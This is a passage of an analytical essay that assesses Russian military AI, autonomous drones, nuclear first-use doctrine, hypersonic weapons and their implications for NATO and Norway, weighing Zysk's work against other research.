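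The missing modem is strong evidence, although it comes mostly from Ukrainian specialists and intelligence, who have an interest in stressing the threat. The evidence that V2Us attack as a coordinated group is weaker. CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled over vehicles and civilians, and attacked. But V2Us intercepted in June and July still had modems, so an operator may have been involved in May. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. Russia.Post describes Russian swarm systems as prototypes.

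If CSIS is right about the later V2Us, Russia has used a lethal autonomous weapon system despite its stated position at the United Nations. That would support Zysk's expectation that ethics would hold Russia back very little. Zysk also discussed Russian experiments with taking humans out of the decision loop in *Why military AI development is a necessity not a choice*, a March 2023 episode of the podcast This Means War.

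Unlike the V2U, much of the Russian drone force still needs a connection to its operators. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that in 2026 Russian forces were looking for alternatives to the Starlink satellite network so that they could repeat their January success against Ukrainian supply lines. They were also using mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for others. Russia would have less need of these connections if most of its drones were autonomous.

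### Has the army changed along with its equipment?

Russia has partly met Zysk's condition. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a centre whose drone operators both fight and teach, and brought experienced volunteer units into it. In 2025 Russia created the Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch, and Estonian intelligence reports that Russia is forming unmanned units across all its services. The new branch may get its own academy as early as 2027.

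Zysk suggested in 2023 that experienced operators and a generation that had grown up with technology could make AI easier to adopt. Volunteers have helped by training drone operators. Project Archangel, founded in 2022, runs courses in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine, and has trained thousands of people. By contrast, CSIS notes that the army gives some contract soldiers only three weeks of training in total before they go to the front.

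*Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (December 2025), a US Army assessment by the CRINK (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) Alliance Project, is less favourable. It calls Russia's deployment of AI-enabled weapons "varied, but insufficient" and describes Russian military culture as resistant to innovation from below. The Molniya and Glaz/Groza are hard to reconcile with that description. Bondar has the better evidence on this question, having followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers, whereas the Army paper supports the point with a news article about Russia falling behind in AI generally. The resistance may still be real, since it would help explain why volunteers had to start these projects outside the army.

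The two accounts also seem to disagree about foreign parts. The CRINK Alliance Project stresses dependence on China, while CSIS found that of 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems, more than half came from American companies and less than 9% from Chinese ones. Both can be right, because CSIS counted components by where the manufacturer is headquartered, and an American chip can reach Russia through a Chinese trader. Chinese parts are also more prominent outside the computer. According to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), Russia's FPV drones, which pilots fly through an onboard camera, rely mainly on Chinese-made components.

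The best support for Zysk's doubts about organisation is *Russia's Selective Adaptation*, a 2026 commentary by Fabrizio Minniti and Giangiuseppe Pili for RUSI, the London defence institute. They find that Russia adapts its tactics and technology quickly but its command very slowly. The Kremlin treats initiative by junior commanders as a political threat, so officers do better by obeying than by acting on what they see. The army also has no professional corps of sergeants that officers could delegate to. Drones now find and hit more targets than headquarters can rank and coordinate, and local successes do not add up to decisive ones.

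By this reasoning, creating a drone branch meets only part of Zysk's condition, because it changes who operates the drones without changing who may make decisions. *Russian Drone Warfare* reports that the Institute for the Study of War even interpreted the new branch as the defence ministry's attempt to enforce state control.

Minniti and Pili add that no military has fundamentally transformed its organisation during a large conventional war. If they are right, Russia was unlikely to meet Zysk's condition in full while fighting in Ukraine, and its failure to do so is weak evidence of how much damage its drones can do in the meantime.

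Adapting does not mean that Russia is winning. In 2026 the Kyiv Independent described a "myriad of problems" that Ukrainian drones were causing Russia, beginning on the front lines. According to the US Army assessment, advantages from AI will probably be short-lived because each side quickly copies the other.

### What counts as AI

Analysts disagree about how mature Russian defence AI is partly because they define AI differently. In Russian terms, most of what Glaz/Groza does is automation, because it applies fixed formulas to a target that a human has chosen, while the V2U's neural network is "intellectualisation". The Molniya falls in between. CSIS calls its guidance AI, but it follows contrast and movement and cannot tell a tank from a lorry. An analyst who counts all three as AI will see it across much of the front, while one who counts only systems like the V2U will see a few advanced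 weapons in a largely human-operated force. Zysk's verdict of early maturity is easier to defend on the narrower definition.

Zysk's judgement that Russia would advance step by step does not depend on the definition, and it has held up well. The Molniya is a simple drone with a cheap camera and modest software, which fits Boulègue's finding that Russian industry struggles to build genuinely new systems. It fits Zysk's account of top-down innovation less well, because the state began paying for it only after volunteers had built it and it had worked in battle.

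## Nuclear escalation and the consequences for NATO and Norway

Cheap drones and faster artillery have helped Russia in Ukraine, but they do not cancel out NATO's advantage in aircraft, satellites and precision weapons. Before turning to AI, Zysk wrote about how Russia might offset that advantage with nuclear weapons. Zysk's later work connects the two subjects, because Russia adds new technology to its nuclear forces much as it adds AI to drones and guns.

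### The evidence for limited first use

Limited nuclear first use means being the first to use one or a few nuclear weapons in a conventional war, to make the opponent stop. Western analysts often call this "escalate to de-escalate". Zysk (2018) argues in *Escalation and Nuclear Weapons in Russia’s Military Strategy* that Russia may be prepared to use nuclear weapons to make up for its conventional weakness. Critics doubted that Russia had such a strategy. In reply, Zysk points to strategic documents, official statements, the weapons Russia buys and deploys, and how its forces operate.

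Non-strategic nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges or lower yields, suit this purpose best. Zysk (2017), in *Nonstrategic nuclear weapons in Russia’s evolving military doctrine*, asks why Russia still needs so many of them after modernising its conventional forces from 2008. After the Soviet collapse, Russia relied on them to compensate for inferior technology until it could develop precision weapons. The conventional forces then improved, but the nuclear weapons kept their central role. Zysk describes them as now part of a mix that also includes long-range nuclear missiles, conventional precision weapons and non-military pressure.

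Russia dropped the Soviet pledge of no first use in 1993. Its 2000 military doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a large conventional attack in situations "critical to the national security" of the country. The 2010 doctrine narrowed this to attacks that threatened "the very existence of the state", and the 2014 doctrine kept that wording. Zysk stresses that all three doctrines permit first use in a conventional war.

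In *Moscow's Nuclear Enigma*, a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article, Olga Oliker stresses instead that the threshold for nuclear use rose in 2010. She argues that Russia has no strategy of going nuclear early and that its policy is close to old-fashioned deterrence. Analysts who disagree often cite Russia's 2017 naval doctrine, which states that readiness to use non-strategic nuclear weapons in an escalating conflict can deter an enemy. Oliker replies that this sentence does not commit Russia to using them first. She also reasons that a government trying to frighten its opponents with a lower threshold would announce it prominently rather than in a naval document.

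That is a good argument against the existence of a declared strategy, but a weaker one against the existence of a secret plan. Kofman and Fink (2020), in *Escalation Management and Nuclear Employment in Russian Military Strategy*, describe published nuclear policies as "contrived signaling documents" that use ambiguity to deter. If so, the doctrines state what Russia reserves the right to do but reveal little about what it would do.

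Exercises once gave clearer evidence. In Zapad-1999, Russian forces simulated nuclear strikes on targets in Norway and the United States with air-launched cruise missiles, and the defence minister said the exercise rehearsed nuclear use after conventional defences had failed. Later exercises are harder to interpret because many involve Iskander and Kalibr missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Oliker therefore argues that these exercises could just as easily be rehearsals for a conventional war.

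The evidence from weapons purchases is ambiguous in the same way. Oliker cites a conservative estimate that Russia had about 2,000 tactical nuclear weapons in 2018, compared with a few hundred American ones. She thinks Russia keeps their purpose vague to make its adversaries nervous, and notes that Russian officials began stressing the Iskander's nuclear role only after Western analysts had pointed it out.

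Leaked Russian planning documents are better evidence because nobody wrote them for a foreign audience. In the RUSI study *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025) write that the documents suggest nuclear weapons had important tasks in a large war, such as destroying submarines and ships. The Russian military therefore seems to have had real wartime uses for these weapons, but those uses are very different from firing a single warhead to make NATO back down.

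A limited strike would serve its purpose only if the opponent stopped fighting. Oliker writes that most Russian strategists expect a war with the United States to lead to, or even begin with, a massive attack on Russia, including its nuclear forces. But in 1999 a group of Russian military writers proposed using nuclear weapons in a regional war to convince an adversary to back down, while others warned that nobody could control the escalation that followed.

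RUSI's *Russia’s Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons and Its Views of Limited Nuclear War* takes a middle position, which fits this evidence best. It describes Russia's threshold for nuclear use as "probably still quite high" but treats the options for limited and flexible use as a real departure from Soviet practice. Zysk's claim that Russia envisages limited first use is therefore well supported, but there is much less evidence for the further claim that Russia would do this early in a war.

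### Can precision missiles replace nuclear ones?

Some scholars, as Kaushal and Dolzikova recount, argue that better conventional weapons have reduced Russia's reliance on nuclear threats. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small conflict is hard to believe, and carrying it out could be suicidal. A country that can destroy an airbase or a power station with conventional missiles can make that more credible threat before a nuclear one. On this view, in 2010 Russia raised its declared threshold for using nuclear weapons because it had such missiles or expected to have them soon.

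Zysk accepts part of this. In the 2021 article, she reports that the Russian General Staff expected long-range precision weapons, especially hypersonic ones, to take over much of strategic deterrence from nuclear forces. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, promised to quadruple the number of non-nuclear strategic weapons by 2021. But Zysk writes that any such transition "is still in the future". Russia would have to afford many missiles, as well as the satellites, sensors and command systems to find distant targets, especially moving ones.

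The timing supports her caution. When Russia raised its nuclear threshold in 2010, the Kh-101 air-launched cruise missile was only entering service in small numbers. Even in 2020, according to Kaushal and Dolzikova, the navy and air force could fire about 1,300 cruise missiles, which is few for a European war with hundreds of targets. A former General Staff officer estimated that suppressing NATO's air operations would take a minimum of about 500 missiles, and assumed that about 18 would seriously disrupt one airbase.

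The war in Ukraine suggests that such estimates were too low. In the first days of the invasion, Russia fired six to eight cruise missiles at the Ozerne airbase and five at Starokostiantyniv, but does not seem to have destroyed a large share of Ukraine's aircraft. It has since used missiles faster than it probably planned, and lost many to Western air defences. A war against NATO would involve more bases and more interceptors.

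Russian officers also give conventional missiles a role before nuclear use, rather than in place of it. Major General Andrei Sterlin and two co-authors wrote in 2019 that conventional strikes suit local wars, where nuclear use is politically unrealistic. They wrote that in a war across Europe, strikes on critical civilian infrastructure would come before nuclear use. Kaushal and Dolzikova infer that such strikes would make the nuclear threat more believable, because the opponent would have to retaliate on a scale that changed the war.

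Precision missiles have probably reduced Russia's need for nuclear threats against a weaker neighbour, but Zysk's 2021 judgement still holds when the opponent is NATO.

### Doctrine since the invasion

Vladimir Putin outlined changes to nuclear doctrine in September 2024. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons*, the new version also aims Russia's nuclear deterrence at non-nuclear states allied with a nuclear power, which includes most of NATO. It adds a massive attack from air and space as a ground for nuclear use, and lowers the threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack from a threat to the state's existence to a critical threat to its integrity, according to Kaushal and Dolzikova. They think the new conditions may still be restrictive.

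In May 2024, Russia held an exercise with non-strategic nuclear weapons in its Southern Military District. Moscow presented it as a response to threats by Western officials, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Oliker's objection about ambiguous missiles does not apply, because Russia called the exercise nuclear. The exercise shows that Russia practises with these weapons and wants the West to know, but we would expect the same if Russia only wanted to intimidate.

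Kaushal and Dolzikova argue that limited nuclear use has become harder for Russia, though its threats have grown louder. Firing one or two weapons makes sense only if the rest of the arsenal is safe. If the United States could destroy most of the arsenal, a small Russian strike might prompt the Americans to try. From about 2017, Russian military writers increasingly feared that the United States was acquiring this ability by combining accurate nuclear warheads, conventional precision missiles and missile defences.

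In 2020 Russia dropped language about flexible nuclear use from its doctrine and made the launch of any ballistic missile at its territory a possible trigger for a nuclear response. But Russia would find it hard to threaten uncontrollable escalation and a carefully limited strike at the same time. Better air defences also make a limited strike harder in practice, because Russia might have to fire several nuclear missiles to be sure that one got through, and the attack would no longer look limited.

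Much of this is inference. Kaushal and Dolzikova found no direct Russian statement that the flexible options had lost credibility, and they describe the trend as reversible. They do have some support from inside the Russian system, where Admiral Sergei Avakyants, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, and two well-known strategists have criticised Russia for returning to a rigid Cold War doctrine of large-scale retaliation.

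If Kaushal and Dolzikova are right, Russia may still want the option Zysk described in 2018 but find it more dangerous to use. European missile defences could help NATO by weakening Russian nuclear blackmail before a war, but a Russia with fewer small-scale options would be harder to stop from escalating once a war had begun.

Western beliefs about Russian strategy also affect the danger of escalation. Zysk notes that the United States justified new nuclear capabilities partly by the assessment that Russia envisages limited first use. One is the W76-2, a five-kiloton warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Russia could not easily tell whether a missile carrying it was the start of a disarming attack. Oliker wanted Washington to rely more on conventional weapons instead, because Russia fears those too and they do not encourage it to add more small nuclear warheads in response.

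### Hypersonic missiles, autonomy and warning time

Zysk considers hypersonic missiles Russia's clearest success in new military technology. Like ordinary long-range ballistic missiles, they fly at more than five times the speed of sound, but they can also manoeuvre. According to the 2021 article, they can divert to targets hundreds of kilometres to either side of their original course, so a defender may not know what they are aimed at until late in the flight. They also pass through a layer between the atmosphere and space that American sensors cover poorly.

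In December 2019, Russia announced the deployment of Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle carried by an intercontinental missile. Zysk puts the range of the air-launched Kinzhal at over 2,000 kilometres and that of the Tsirkon cruise missile at roughly 500 to 1,000. Russian leaders justify these weapons mainly as a way to get past American missile defences, although some experts think they solve a problem that does not exist.

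Zysk infers that hypersonic missiles could make crises less stable, especially if they carry conventional warheads. Defence against them may be so expensive that attacking first looks attractive. A government with only minutes to react, and no clear idea of the target, might also assume the worst. The reasoning is plausible, but Zysk presents it as a possibility and gives no example of it happening.

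Russia is adding autonomy to several parts of its nuclear forces. In the 2023 study, Zysk writes that Russia gives priority to faster decisions, to protecting its forces and to weapons that can defeat missile defences. The study's examples include Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Zysk also reports that the guidance of the Sarmat intercontinental missile and the Kinzhal has elements of AI and autonomy.

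This is one of the weakest parts of the study because Zysk gives no source for these claims and does not explain what the AI does. A drone that crosses an ocean underwater must steer itself for long periods because radio barely penetrates seawater, but it can do this without machine learning. Elsewhere, Zysk lists the Soviet-era nuclear command system Perimetr under automation, so long-standing automatic functions are not evidence of new AI.

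Poseidon and Burevestnik also provide little evidence about limited first use. Kaushal and Dolzikova treat Poseidon and Avangard as insurance against a disarming American strike, since they would let Russia retaliate even against good missile defences. This role fits Oliker's picture of deterrence better than it fits a plan for a small strike in a regional war. Burevestnik has also had significant test failures.

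Faster decision-making is a more serious concern, because commanders would have little time to notice if a system advising them during an incoming attack mistook a conventional missile for a nuclear one. This scenario is an inference, and Zysk does not document any Russian use of machine learning to decide on a nuclear launch.

### NATO's networks and its soldiers' phones

Western forces depend on satellites, data links and command networks to find targets and coordinate attacks. Zysk thinks Russia aims at these systems because it cannot match the forces that use them. In 2015 Russia merged air defence, missile defence, electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons into the new Aerospace Forces, which Zysk expects to play a key role in a regional war. Their weapons include anti-satellite missiles and manoeuvring spacecraft. Russia also has a laser called Peresvet, which has officially been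 on duty with five missile divisions since December 2019 and provides cover for mobile missile launchers.

NATO should therefore plan for losing satellites or communications early in a war. Zysk documents the organisation and the programmes better than their effectiveness, and AI is only one part of the programmes. According to the study, Russia is working on adding AI to many of these systems, but the anti-satellite missiles would be dangerous without it.

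Cyber and influence operations avoid NATO's conventional strength. The 2021 article predicts that influence operations will become more prominent in Russian strategy, and cites the military scholar Sergei Chvarkov, who argues that attacks through information systems are hard to retaliate against. Russia's losses in Ukraine strengthen the case for these methods, which do not require the brigades that Russia must now rebuild.

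Zysk's most concrete example is the drones and ground equipment that Russia developed to imitate mobile phone towers, so that soldiers' phones connect to them. The operators can then intercept or jam calls, collect personal information and send messages. Some messages contained seemingly compromising details about commanders, and others showed that the sender knew about a soldier's family. Russia used these methods in eastern Ukraine and Syria, and Zysk reports that it also directed them at NATO soldiers in the Baltic states who were part of the Enhanced Forward Presence, the alliance's deployment of multinational troops on its eastern flank.

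The Baltic case rests partly on press reports quoting Western officials. Zysk places it under AI-enabled influence operations, but the operation as described could have been done without AI, using a false phone tower, stolen data and a person writing messages. AI could make this established Russian method easier to carry out by sorting the data and writing a different message for each soldier. The case gives NATO a reason to control soldiers' phones on deployment whether or not Russia has added AI yet.

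### Norway and the High North

Norway borders the Kola Peninsula, where Russia bases most of its Northern Fleet. Around the turn of 2024, Zysk said in an interview for High North News' *Russia's Forces in the High North* that Russia had sent about 80% of its northern land forces to Ukraine. She assessed that these forces had suffered heavy losses and would take a few years to rebuild, while the naval and air forces were largely intact.

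An invasion by land had therefore become less likely for the time being, but the main military reason for the fleet's presence was still to protect the submarines that would let Russia strike back after a nuclear attack. Eight of the fleet's 26 submarines were of this strategic type in 2023. Zysk added that long-range precision weapons in the north still threatened targets in Europe and the sea routes across the North Atlantic, which NATO would need in order to reinforce Norway.

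The same region thus holds weapons that NATO would want to destroy in a conventional war and weapons that Russia considers essential to its survival. Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to attacks that threatened its control over its nuclear arsenal. An allied attack on northern bases or ships could come close to meeting that condition even if its aim were purely conventional. Zysk does not draw this conclusion in the interview, but it follows from her description of the fleet.

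Zysk was less alarmed about peacetime. She saw some risk of accidents or misunderstandings, partly because the Northern Fleet might be short of personnel and maintenance, but did not think the risk had grown significantly over the previous year. A hotline connects the fleet with the Norwegian Joint Headquarters. Zysk expected Russia to do little more than make its usual complaints about Nordic Response, a March 2024 exercise with more than 20,000 soldiers.

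Zysk does not link AI directly to Norway's security in the interview. The nearest connection is Poseidon, which the Northern Fleet's submarine Belgorod is meant to carry. Zysk thinks Poseidon's likely targets include ports, cities and large groups of transport ships, and she describes the High North as an important test bed for such weapons.

Zysk's warning about undersea infrastructure is a more immediate concern for Norway. She singled out GUGI, the Russian navy's directorate for deep-sea research, which operates mainly from the High North and has developed ways to attack critical infrastructure. Anonymous Western officials interviewed by Reuters and cited by High North News said that in spring 2026 Russian submarines simulated the use of new technology for disabling undersea cables near Svalbard, the Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. GUGI reportedly ran the exercise, and Norway, Britain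 and the United States exposed and thwarted it. Norway has also eased its restrictions on allied surveillance in the High North.
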